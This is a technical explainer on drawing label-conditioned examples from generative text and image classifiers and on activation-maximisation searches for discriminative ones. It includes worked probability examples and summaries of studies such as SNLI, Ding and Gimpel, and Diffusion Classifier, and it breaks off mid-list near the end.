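# Generating Examples from a Classifier, Label by Label, to See What It Has Learned

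## Generative classifiers and the sentence-pair task used to study them

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a label, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or one of four news topics. It can be discriminative or generative. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, and returns the most probable label. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of an input given a label. For a review, it estimates how likely a positive review is to consist of exactly these words, and how likely a negative review is to do so.

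A generative classifier can compute how probable a text is under each label, so it can also generate texts for each label that a person can read. Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, did this with a news classifier, among others, and reported that the samples showed the salient characteristics of each label even when the training set was very small. How much a person can learn about the classifier from such samples depends on how the model classifies and how it generates text. Both processes use the same probabilities, but in different ways.

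### From Bayes' rule to a decision

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of probability:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y), the prior, is how common the label is before anyone looks at the text, and p(x) is how common the text is across all labels. When a classifier compares labels for one fixed text, p(x) is the same number every time, so dropping it cannot change which label wins. What remains is the decision rule of every generative classifier:

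predicted label = argmax over y of p(x|y) p(y)

where "argmax" means the label that makes the product largest.

A toy case shows the rule at work. Suppose every review is two words long and the only words are "good" and "slow". In positive reviews each word is "good" with probability 0.8 and "slow" with probability 0.2. In negative reviews the figures are 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose also that the two words are independent once the label is fixed, which is the assumption behind the old and simple method called naive Bayes. Multiplying gives the probability of every possible review:

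| Review | Probability if positive | Probability if negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good good | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| good slow | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| slow good | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| slow slow | 0.04 | 0.49 |

If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the products for "good slow" are 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 for positive and 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105 for negative, so the classifier answers "negative", with probability 0.105/0.185, or about 57%. With the same table but a prior in which three quarters of all reviews are positive, the products become 0.12 and 0.0525, and the classifier answers "positive", with probability about 70%.

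Taking logarithms often helps because it turns products into sums. The log-likelihood ratio, log p(x|y) − log p(x|y'), measures the evidence in a text for label y over label y'. In natural logarithms, "good" contributes +0.98 in favour of "positive" and "slow" contributes −1.25, for a total of −0.27. The three-to-one prior adds 1.10, which raises the total to +0.83 and changes the predicted label to "positive". A word that is equally probable under both labels contributes zero, however often it appears.

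A discriminative classifier could produce the same 57% without containing either column of the table, because it needs only the split between the labels for each text. That split does not indicate whether "slow slow" is a common review or a rare one, so the classifier has no distribution over reviews to sample from.

### Scoring a text word by word

No one can write out such a table for real text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts a typical vocabulary at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Text models get around this with the chain rule of probability:

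p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|x₁, y) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the label and all earlier words. The equation is exact and requires no assumptions about language. Deleting the earlier words from every factor gives naive Bayes.

At each position, a neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The vocabulary also contains an end-of-text symbol, so the model assigns a probability to stopping. Aboulalaâ explains that a model must eventually reach this symbol with probability one, or some of its probability goes to texts that never end.

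There is more than one way to give a generative classifier the label. In the first neural comparison of generative and discriminative designs for text, *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) used an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of the text from word to word. They gave each label a label embedding, a learned list of 100 numbers, and attached it to the running summary before every prediction. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They replaced the usual "beginning of text" token with a special start token for each label, and every later word can depend on that token. With either method, classifying a text means running it through the network once per label, adding up the log-probabilities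 of its words plus the log of the label's prior probability, and picking the label with the highest total.

Accuracy depends heavily on how strongly the label influences the words. Ding and Gimpel built a model in which the label could affect the words only through an intermediate variable, then added a direct connection from label to words. Accuracy rose in all thirty combinations of dataset and training-set size, by 0.4 to 44.6 percentage points. This fits the decision rule, because if the label barely changes the word probabilities, the log-likelihood ratio stays near zero and the classifier has little basis for choosing a label.

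### Running the model forwards: greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

A generative classifier can use the same factors to generate a text as it does to score one. As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains, the conditional distributions a model learns from data become its rules for sampling new data. To generate a negative review, the classifier fixes the label at "negative", computes the distribution over first words, chooses a word and appends it, then does the same for the second word, and continues until it chooses the end symbol. The only thing left to specify is how to choose each word, and the procedure for doing so is called decoding.

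Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. In the toy case, it yields "slow slow" for "negative" and "good good" for "positive". Because it produces only one text per label, a reader would never learn that three in ten words in negative reviews are "good". It also doesn't always find the most probable text overall, since a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations.

Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. Under the negative label, it produces "slow slow" 49% of the time, one of the mixed reviews 42% of the time, and "good good" 9% of the time. The sampler is working correctly when it produces "good good", because the model gives that text a 9% probability under the negative label. But with equal priors, the same model would classify "good good" as positive with a probability of about 88%. A label-conditioned example, meaning a text produced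 under a chosen label, can therefore be classified under a different label by the model that produced it.

Temperature adjusts decoding between these behaviours. The decoder divides all the logits by a number τ before applying the softmax. At τ = 1 the distribution stays as the model learned it, as τ approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding, and as τ grows all words become equally likely. For a negative review in the toy case, the probability of "slow" goes from 0.70 to 0.84 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.60 at τ = 2. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature sampling as solutions to one problem, a trade-off between the model's score and a penalty term. In practice, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), people usually find a temperature by ad hoc experiment for each application. Generated examples used as evidence about a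 classifier therefore also reflect the choice of decoder.

### Natural language inference and the SNLI dataset

Reviews are a loose target, because almost any grumble counts as a negative one. Natural language inference is much tighter. Each example consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The usual dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Their instructions to annotators used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." and gave one hypothesis for each label:

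| Label | What the annotator had to write | Example hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | a caption that is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | a caption that might be true of the photo | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | a caption that is definitely false of the photo | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The premises were photo captions from an earlier collection called Flickr30k. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw these captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each, one per label. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs. The hypotheses were shorter than the premises, averaging 8.3 tokens compared with 14.1.

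In earlier datasets, it could be unclear whether two sentences referred to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Both sentences in an SNLI pair describe one photo, so annotators could usually assume that the dogs in the field and the pets on the couch were the same animals, which makes that pair a contradiction.

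Bowman and colleagues then had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels, including the writer's own, agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. The majority label matched the writer's intended label for 91.2% of the pairs and differed from it for 6.8%, while the other 2% had no majority. Agreement was weakest for neutral pairs. These figures are a useful reference point for machine-written hypotheses, since the human writers were also trying to match a given label.

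What makes SNLI such a natural fit for a generative classifier is the order in which people made it. The annotator had a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis. A generative classifier for this task estimates exactly that step, p(hypothesis | premise, label). Bayes' rule works as before, with the premise held fixed throughout:

p(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p(hypothesis | premise, label) × p(label | premise)

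Each worker had to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so the last factor is one third for every label and doesn't affect the comparison. GenNLI, the sentence-pair classifier from *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020), works this way. It uses both a label embedding and a label-specific start token.

A known flaw of the same procedure is that people who have to invent a false caption fall back on habits, which can reveal the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) could identify the label from the hypothesis alone about 67% of the time.

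### Where generative text classifiers stand

Discriminative classifiers are still the default. In experiments by Yogatama and colleagues, they were also more accurate when training data was plentiful. On Yelp reviews labeled with one to five stars, the discriminative LSTM scored 59.6% and the generative model with the shared network scored 52.7%. With 5 to 1,000 examples per label, the generative model was more accurate on almost every dataset. Statisticians had already proved a similar pattern for simple linear models, where the generative version learns faster but levels off at a higher error rate.

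Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, in 2,835 training runs over nine datasets. The earlier pattern held only in part. Among the smallest models, which had a single layer, only the discriminative encoder kept improving as data grew. The generative classifiers did best among twelve-layer models when data was scarce. With full data, a hybrid performed best: a masked language model that fills in a blank where the label should be. All the models started from random weights, so the results may not apply to large pre-trained ones.

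More recent work has mostly found drawbacks to generative classifiers. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, found that fully generative classifiers make it easier for an attacker to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, moved trained classifiers from full precision on a graphics processor to a compressed version on an ordinary processor. The discriminative classifier changed about 0.3% of its labels and the fully generative one about 5.6%, partly because small numerical errors accumulate in a score that sums over every word. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, disagree with Li and colleagues about whether generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but aren't what the task asks about.

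A generative classifier needs one pass through the network per label. Some researchers avoid this by moving the label to the end of the text, so that the model predicts it as the last word. In the 2025 comparison, this variant generally did better than the true generative classifier once data was plentiful. However, it can't generate examples for a chosen label, because a left-to-right model of this kind produces the whole text before the label.

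## Drawing examples from a classifier one label at a time

A generative classifier uses the same distribution, p(x|y), to classify texts and to generate examples of a label. Its examples are therefore more informative about what it has learned than texts from an unrelated generator, which could be excellent and still reveal nothing about the classifier.

A reader can't learn much about a label from one sample, because much of any text has nothing to do with its label. A generated sports item might mention Dallas and a Monday, but so might a business item. To deal with this, the reader can make a matched comparison by generating a second sample from the same inputs, with only the label changed, and seeing how the two differ.

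The toy reviews from the previous section show why the matching matters. The word "good" has probability 0.8 in positive reviews and 0.3 in negative ones. A sampler can choose each word by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and writing "good" if u is below that probability and "slow" otherwise. If both labels share the same u, their words differ only when u is between 0.3 and 0.8, which happens half the time. When they differ, the positive review always gets "good". With a fresh u for each label, the words differ 62% of the time, and in 6% of cases the positive review gets "slow" while the negative one gets "good". Even two positive reviews would differ at a given word 32% of the time with separate draws, and sharing the random numbers removes that variation.

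This works less well for longer texts. Each word depends on the earlier ones, so if two versions differ at word three, word ten may differ only because of that. It helps to hold fixed something that shapes the whole text, such as the latent variable in some models, a quantity the model uses to generate text but that isn't annotated in the data.

### News items from a latent-variable classifier

Ding and Gimpel added a latent variable c to a generative text classifier. Their best-performing model splits the joint probability of text, label and latent variable like this:

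p(x, y, c) = p(x|c, y) p(c) p(y)

In the analysed classifier, c takes one of ten values. Each value has its own embedding, which the network uses alongside the label embedding to predict each word. Training maximises the log-probability of the texts and labels summed over all ten values, so the values come to represent whatever helps predict the words. Since p(c) doesn't depend on y, each value has the same prior probability under every label, and someone can fix c and change y without making that value of c less likely under the model.

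The latent variable also made the classifier more accurate when training data was scarce. On AG News, a collection of short news items labelled world, sports, business or sci/tech, it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 61.4% with 20 training texts per label, and by 0.1 points with the full training set.

Ding and Gimpel generated the samples with a model trained on 4,000 AG News texts, 1,000 per label. They first worked out what the values of c meant by assigning each held-out text to its most probable value, then reading through the resulting groups and counting frequent words. The four labels were spread almost evenly across the ten groups, so c did not simply duplicate the label. One value went with future and progressive tenses, another with place names, another with numbers and money, and another with symbols and web links. Two of the ten had no pattern they could name.

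They then generated texts by setting c and the label by hand and sampling at temperature 0.6. These are some of the results:

| Label | c = 3 (place names) | c = 6 (numbers and money) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World | A Beijing dateline, then a garbled sentence about a truce and a parliament | An Israeli helicopter gunship fires a missile "among $ 5 million" |
| Sports | The Dallas Cowboys, with Miami and the Hurricanes | A World Cup final with a figure of 8.75 billion |
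| Business | Las Vegas and the casino operator Caesars Entertainment | Biogen Idec considers a bid of more than 8.5 billion euros for Elan |
| Sci/tech | Sun Microsystems in San Francisco | JVC cameras with their prices |

Each column is a matched comparison in which place names or sums of money keep appearing while the topic changes with the label. Ding and Gimpel concluded that the samples fitted both the labels and their own interpretations of c.

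That conclusion comes from reading the samples. The paper prints twelve and doesn't test them quantitatively, for example by counting how many fit their label or comparing them with human judgements. Many of the sentences are barely grammatical, which Ding and Gimpel put down to the small training set. Yet their latent-variable classifiers trained on this much data labelled about 85% of AG News items correctly, so a model can classify fairly well even when the text it generates is poor.

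The fluent samples have a different problem because they may be copied from the training data. The Biogen item, for example, is coherent to the end, while most sentences in the set are not. Searching the 4,000 training texts would show whether the network reproduced one of them almost whole. If it did, the item is evidence about one news story and much weaker evidence about what the model learned about business news in general.

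The sampling also differed from the classification in two ways. To classify, the model sums over every value of c:

predicted label = argmax over y of Σ p(x|c, y) p(c) p(y), summed over c

To generate samples, Ding and Gimpel picked one value of the latent variable, so each sample shows one component of the distribution used for classification. The temperature of 0.6 also changed the word probabilities. In the toy reviews, it would move "good" from 0.80 to 0.91 under the positive label and from 0.30 to 0.20 under the negative one, widening the gap from 50 points to 71. For rare words, the gap shrinks. If a word had probability 10% under one label and 2% under the other, with a single alternative word, those figures would drop to 2.5% and 0.15%. A reader of low-temperature samples will overestimate the differences in common words and may never see the rare ones, even though a rare word can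 be strong evidence for a label when it appears.

### Film reviews from one latent state

Three years earlier, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2016) made the same kind of comparison with film reviews in *Variational Autoencoder for Semi-supervised Text Classification*. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a text into a distribution over a latent state z, and a decoder, which generates a text from z. Here z is a list of 50 numbers, and the decoder also receives the sentiment label. Xu and colleagues chose several latent states and generated a negative and a positive review from each.

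Changing the label while keeping the same latent state reversed the verdict but kept the sentence frame. One state gave "what a waste of time!!!" under the negative label and "what a great movie!!!" under the positive one. Another produced two sentences beginning "if you haven't seen this film", followed by advice not to waste time under the negative label and not to miss it under the positive one. A plot of the latent states also showed no separation between positive and negative reviews, which suggests that z did not encode sentiment.

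There are two reasons to be careful with these pairs. Xu and colleagues printed six, under a caption that calls them "nice" generated sentences, so they are a selection. The pairs are also evidence about what the decoder learned, and only indirectly about the classifier, which is a separate LSTM. The decoder helps train the classifier on unlabelled reviews, but the final label doesn't come from the decoder's probabilities.

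The decoder's use of the label still mattered for accuracy, though. In an earlier version, the decoder received the label only at the first word and learned to ignore it, because a few preceding words were usually enough to predict the next one. With 2,500 labelled reviews, that version had an error rate of 17.8%, about the same as an LSTM trained without any unlabelled data. Feeding the label in at every word cut the error to 10.3%. Xu and colleagues also tested the decoder as a generative classifier by measuring how often it scored a review higher under the correct label. That figure rose along with the accuracy of the separate network. It is a more useful check on the decoder than six attractive pairs, because it covers every labelled review.

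### How a diffusion model classifies an image

Most recent work on matched comparisons uses images, and most of the generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image x, mixes it with random noise ε, and has the network predict the noise from the mixture and a label or caption:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the timestep t increases, so at small t the image is almost intact and at large t it is almost all noise.

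Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such a model into a classifier without any further training. Their method, called Diffusion Classifier, works as follows:

1. Pick a random timestep t between 1 and 1,000 and a random noise pattern ε.
2. Mix them with the test image to get xₜ.
3. For each candidate label, ask the network to predict the noise in xₜ, and record the squared difference from the true ε.
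4. Repeat with new timesteps and noise patterns, and average the errors for each label.
5. Return the label with the lowest average error.

This again follows from Bayes' rule. We can't compute p(x|y) exactly for a diffusion model, but its logarithm has a lower bound that equals, up to a constant and some weights, the negative of the average noise-prediction error. The label with the lowest error is therefore approximately the one under which the image is most probable. If all labels are equally common beforehand, it is also approximately the most probable label given the image.

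Step 3 also makes a matched comparison, because it tests every label with the same noise. For a photo of a Great Pyrenees, the error varied widely from one noise pattern to the next, while the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. Suppose one pattern gives errors of 0.50 for Great Pyrenees and 0.52 for Samoyed, and another gives 0.29 and 0.31. The error for Great Pyrenees is lower by 0.02 both times. If the program had tested Great Pyrenees only on the first pattern and Samoyed only on the second, the error for Samoyed would have been lower by 0.19. The researchers compare the method to paired difference tests in statistics. The blood-cell classifier in *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) runs an actual paired t-test on the errors and keeps drawing noise until one class remains or it reaches a limit.

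All of this is slow. Diffusion Classifier took 18 seconds per image to reach 87.3% accuracy on a pet-breed dataset, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it took about 1,000 seconds per image.

### How it generates an image for a label

To generate an image, the same network starts from pure noise. It predicts the noise given the chosen label, a sampler removes part of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean image is left. Some samplers add no further randomness, so the starting noise and the label fully determine the image. With these samplers, starting twice from the same noise with two different labels gives a simple matched comparison. In their 2025 work on shortcuts, Li and colleagues also used one fixed starting noise to follow a hair-colour classifier through training.

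Generation can also start from a real image with some noise added, which keeps the layout while the label determines the rest. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) did this with chest X-rays and photos of skin lesions. They regenerated a partly noised image under each diagnosis and mapped where the results differed. Under the healthy label, a malignant lesion changed colour and intensity, and an X-ray with fluid around the lungs showed less fluid. The researchers argue that such maps reveal how the model makes its decision.

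The images overstate the label's influence, however. Favero and colleagues generated them with classifier-free guidance, a common technique in which the network makes one prediction with the label and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with label − w × prediction without label

They report a guidance scale of 7.5. Putting w = 7.5 into their formula multiplies the label's effect on each prediction by 8.5. Their classification formula contains no guidance. Guidance can also change where the samples fall. In a toy experiment in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), it mainly steered the samples for one class away from the other class. A guided image is good for making a faint difference visible, but that difference isn't the same size as the one the classifier uses.

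Even without guidance, generation differs from classification because it chains its denoising steps together, so early steps affect all later ones. Classification adds up many single denoising steps, each starting from a noised copy of the test image.

### What generated images revealed about image classifiers

Generated images and classification errors clearly agreed for two cat breeds, Birman and Ragdoll. In 2023, Li and colleagues reconstructed a photo of a Birman under each breed name and got nearly the same image both times, which suggested that the classifier did not distinguish the breeds well. It classified the cat as a Ragdoll, and its accuracy on the two breeds was 45%. Fine-tuning on 175 images of them raised that accuracy to 85%.

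Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, made a much broader study. They built classifiers from two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and from Parti, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much like a language model generates text. They compared these classifiers with 52 discriminative models and with laboratory data from 90 people, using 17 sets of unusual images that included sketches, silhouettes and blurred photos.

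Their most striking result concerns images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among all decisions that follow either the shape or the texture:

| Classifier | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| Imagen | 99% |
| People (average) | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Parti | 92% |
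| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% |
| ResNet-50, a standard discriminative model | 21% |

Generated images helped to explain this. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions the diffusion models used for classification had usually lost their texture. They suspected that noise was the cause, since it wipes out fine detail before outlines. So they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images had noise too. This is about the best use of generated examples in this area, because the researchers used them to form a guess about the cause and then tested it. Diffusion-style noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti has a strong shape bias and isn't a diffusion model.

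All three models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also struggled to draw "an upside-down image of a dog". This second link between generating and classifying is only a correlation, but it suggests that a failure in one task is a reason to check the other.

They also tried to build a classifier from Muse, a model that fills in masked parts of an image, by regenerating a test image under each label and choosing the label whose result was closest to the original. This classifier did no better than chance. When Muse couldn't produce a convincing version for a label, it returned something very close to the original image, so the method favored labels that had little effect on the image. For a bottle with the texture of a bear, the closest match came from the label "airplane".

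More recent work has found weaknesses that the shape results don't reveal. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier depended more on backgrounds. Changing the background texture cut its accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4%, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%. When the wrong caption misnamed a small object in a scene with a larger one, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 76.8% for OpenCLIP. Both problems follow from the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole picture, so large areas count for more. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a variant that gives more weight to errors on the object itself.

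However, the diffusion classifier was less likely than OpenCLIP to give one object's attribute to another, such as calling a strawberry yellow because there is a banana next to it. Fathi and colleagues report this advantage in every category they tested. It means little for materials and textures, because the diffusion classifier also gave fewer right answers in that category, 7.9% against OpenCLIP's 25.9%.

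They used generation to look at one of these mix-ups directly. They regenerated a picture of a table and a round clock using a caption about "a square table and another object". Squared forms appeared on the clock, and the table hardly changed. When they removed the word "square" from the caption, the distortion disappeared. This matched comparison rules out general reconstruction error as the cause, but it covers only one scene, and they describe it as a qualitative illustration.

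### From a few samples to an estimate

A single generated business item about casinos is enough to show that the model can write about casinos under the label "business". Showing that casinos are more common under "business" than under "world" requires counting how often they appear in samples from each label, and this takes more samples than most people expect.

Suppose a feature appears in 30% of the texts a model generates for label A and 40% of those it generates for label B. A reader who looks at one independent sample of each will see the feature only in B's text 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7) and only in A's text 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). In the other 54% of cases, either both texts have the feature or neither does. Even with ten samples per label, A's set will contain the feature at least as often as B's about 40% of the time.

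The standard calculation gives the number of samples per label, n, needed to detect the difference reliably. The usual requirements are a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference, and 80% power, which means the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five.

The difference between the two observed shares has a variance of

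(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n = 0.45 / n

and its standard error is the square root of that. To pass the test, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of outcomes to clear that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true difference of 0.10 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

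n = 2.80² × 0.45 / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 350 samples per label, and detecting a five-point difference takes roughly four times as many. Ding and Gimpel printed three samples per label. That was enough to see a difference between sports and business, because topic words differ enormously between those labels, but it is too few to establish anything subtler.

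Matching the samples, so that each pair shares its latent variable or starting noise, can reduce the number needed. The 0.45 in the formula then becomes d − 0.01, where d is the share of pairs in which only one sample has the feature. Independent samples have d = 0.46, which gives the same 353. In the best case, whenever the sample for A has the feature, its match for B does too, so d is only 0.10 and the formula gives about 70 pairs, or closer to 80 with an exact test. How close a real model comes to this depends on how much of the text or image the shared variable or noise controls.

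Estimating how often the classifier's own distribution produces a feature requires samples drawn at temperature 1, without guidance, and with c drawn from p(c) instead of set by hand. Whoever marks the feature shouldn't know which label produced which text. People usually notice a feature by reading samples, which means they have informally tested many others too. Someone who checks twenty features at the 5% level should expect one to look significant by chance even if the label changes nothing, so the feature needs to be counted in a fresh set of samples.

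## Searching for inputs that a discriminative classifier assigns to a label

Nobody can draw examples from a discriminative classifier because, as Yu and Wang explain in *Generator Born from Classifier* (2023), it lacks information about p(x), how common each input is. But it can score any input. Someone who wants to see an example of "lion" can take an arbitrary image and keep making small changes that raise the lion score until the score is high.

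Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this search in 2009 as activation maximisation. Nearly all the work on it uses images, because the search can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly but can only replace one word with another.

### One step of the search

Let a(x) be the classifier's score, or logit, for the chosen label, and let R(x) be a penalty that grows as x looks less natural. The search looks for

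x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

In their survey of the method, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the update for each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The two gradients give the directions in which a small change to the image raises the score and the penalty fastest, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. Backpropagation computes the gradients, as it does in training, but here the image changes and the network's weights stay fixed.

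In an example with a two-pixel image, the score is a(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and the penalty is R(x) = 0.5(x₁² + x₂²). The search starts from the random image (0.1, −0.2), which scores 0. The score's gradient there is (2, 1) and the penalty's is (0.1, −0.2). With both step sizes at 0.1, the first step gives (0.29, −0.08), which scores 0.50. The steps shrink as the two gradients become equal, and the search settles at (2, 1), with a score of 5. Without the penalty, the search would never settle, because every step would add 0.5 to the score. In a real network, the score's gradient depends on the image, so the search may stop at a local maximum.

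Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied this kind of penalised search to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They maximised the logit rather than the probability, because a search can raise a label's probability just by lowering the logits of other labels. But an image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" may also raise the logit for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues favour the logarithm of the probability, which takes the other labels into account. Maximising it produces a picture of what separates a label from the rest, which is closer to the classifier's actual decision than a picture of what raises that label's logit.

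### Why the search finds noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for high-scoring images without requiring them to look natural. They used LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits with an error rate under 1%, and AlexNet, which classifies photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes images and keeps those that raise the classifier's confidence in some label. One version changed individual pixels, and the other changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns.

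| Classifier | What the search changed | Median confidence reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | Pixels | 99.99% within 200 generations |
| LeNet | Pattern network | 99.99% within 200 generations |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 labels reached 99% |
| AlexNet | Pattern network | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

Most of the high-scoring images looked like static or abstract patterns. Gradient ascent on AlexNet also reached 99.99% with images that were mostly unrecognisable.

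Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because these classifiers learn p(y|x) and not p(x). A discriminative classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label, and a region can be far larger than the part of it that training images occupy. The classifier confidently labels an image deep inside the lion region as a lion, even if nothing like it appeared in training.

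Such images are easy to find because the input has so many pixels. An input of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours contains 154,587 numbers. Suppose that near some image, the label's score has a slope of either 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each number, with no visible pattern in the signs. Changing every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increases the score raises it by 154,587 × 0.0001, or about 15. If the other labels' scores stay the same, the odds in favour of the label increase more than five-million-fold, while a person would see only faint speckle.

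So high confidence doesn't mean that an image is typical of its label, but the fooling images are still some evidence about the classifier. The evolved "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the researchers removed some repeated elements from an image, confidence often fell slightly. This suggests that the score depends more on local parts than on how they fit together.

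They also tried adding fooling images to the training data under a new, separate label. This failed for digits, where new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, the median confidence dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also gave the new label to 45 out of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred using the same kind of pattern network. It had learned to recognise images made by that kind of network, a much narrower skill than telling natural images from unnatural ones.

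### The penalty as a stand-in for p(x)

Bayes' rule, in logarithms, shows what a penalty contributes:

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

The last term is the same for every x. A search that maximises log p(y|x) with the penalty R(x) = −log p(x) is therefore looking for the most probable input under the label. The classifier supplies the first term, and the designer of the search has to supply the second. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the common penalties in this way, as assumptions about which images are likely:

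| Penalty | Assumption about images |
| --- | --- |
| None | All images are equally likely |
| L2: the sum of squared pixel values | Pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image |
| Total variation: the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels | Smooth images are more likely |
| A generator trained on photographs | Only images that the generator can produce are possible |

Adding a little random noise at each step turns the search into an approximate sampler, which gives more varied images.

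### Hand-made penalties and class impressions

Noise is still a problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that maximising only the match to a concept inside a network often produces fine-grained artefacts. The remedies are much the same as a decade ago. *SALVE* (2025), which makes pictures of features inside a network, combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations of the image at each step. The transformations help because a speckle pattern that raises the score only at one exact position no longer does so when the image shifts or rotates slightly.

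In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) call images of this type class impressions. The basic method starts from noise and changes the image step by step to raise the label's logit, randomly rotating, scaling and cropping it between steps. It tends to produce several copies of the same object. For "Madagascar cat", two cats were visible after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. Adding another cat is an easy way to raise the score, and the objective doesn't account for the fact that a photograph usually has just one.

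To get a single object, the researchers let pixels with larger gradients change faster, then found the most active region and restarted from there with a circular mask whose radius grew from 1 to 150 pixels. This gave cleaner pictures, but the single object comes from the mask, so it isn't evidence that the classifier has learned that a cat is one connected thing.

Even with simple penalties, the classifier determines much of the picture, so the results can show what it has learned. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a search for "llama" produced the diamond-shaped wire fences that often appear in photographs of llamas and alpacas. A hand-made penalty contains no information about fences, so the pattern almost certainly came from the classifier, which had learned to use fences as a shortcut for recognizing llamas. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* also reports that the pictures varied between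 runs, even with a fixed random seed, and recommends looking at several.

### Trained generators steered by a frozen classifier

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped changing pixels directly. They used a generator that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had already trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a code, a list of 4,096 numbers taken from a late layer of the classifier CaffeNet. The search then works like this:

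1. The generator G turns the current code h into an image G(h).
2. The classifier scores that image for the chosen label.
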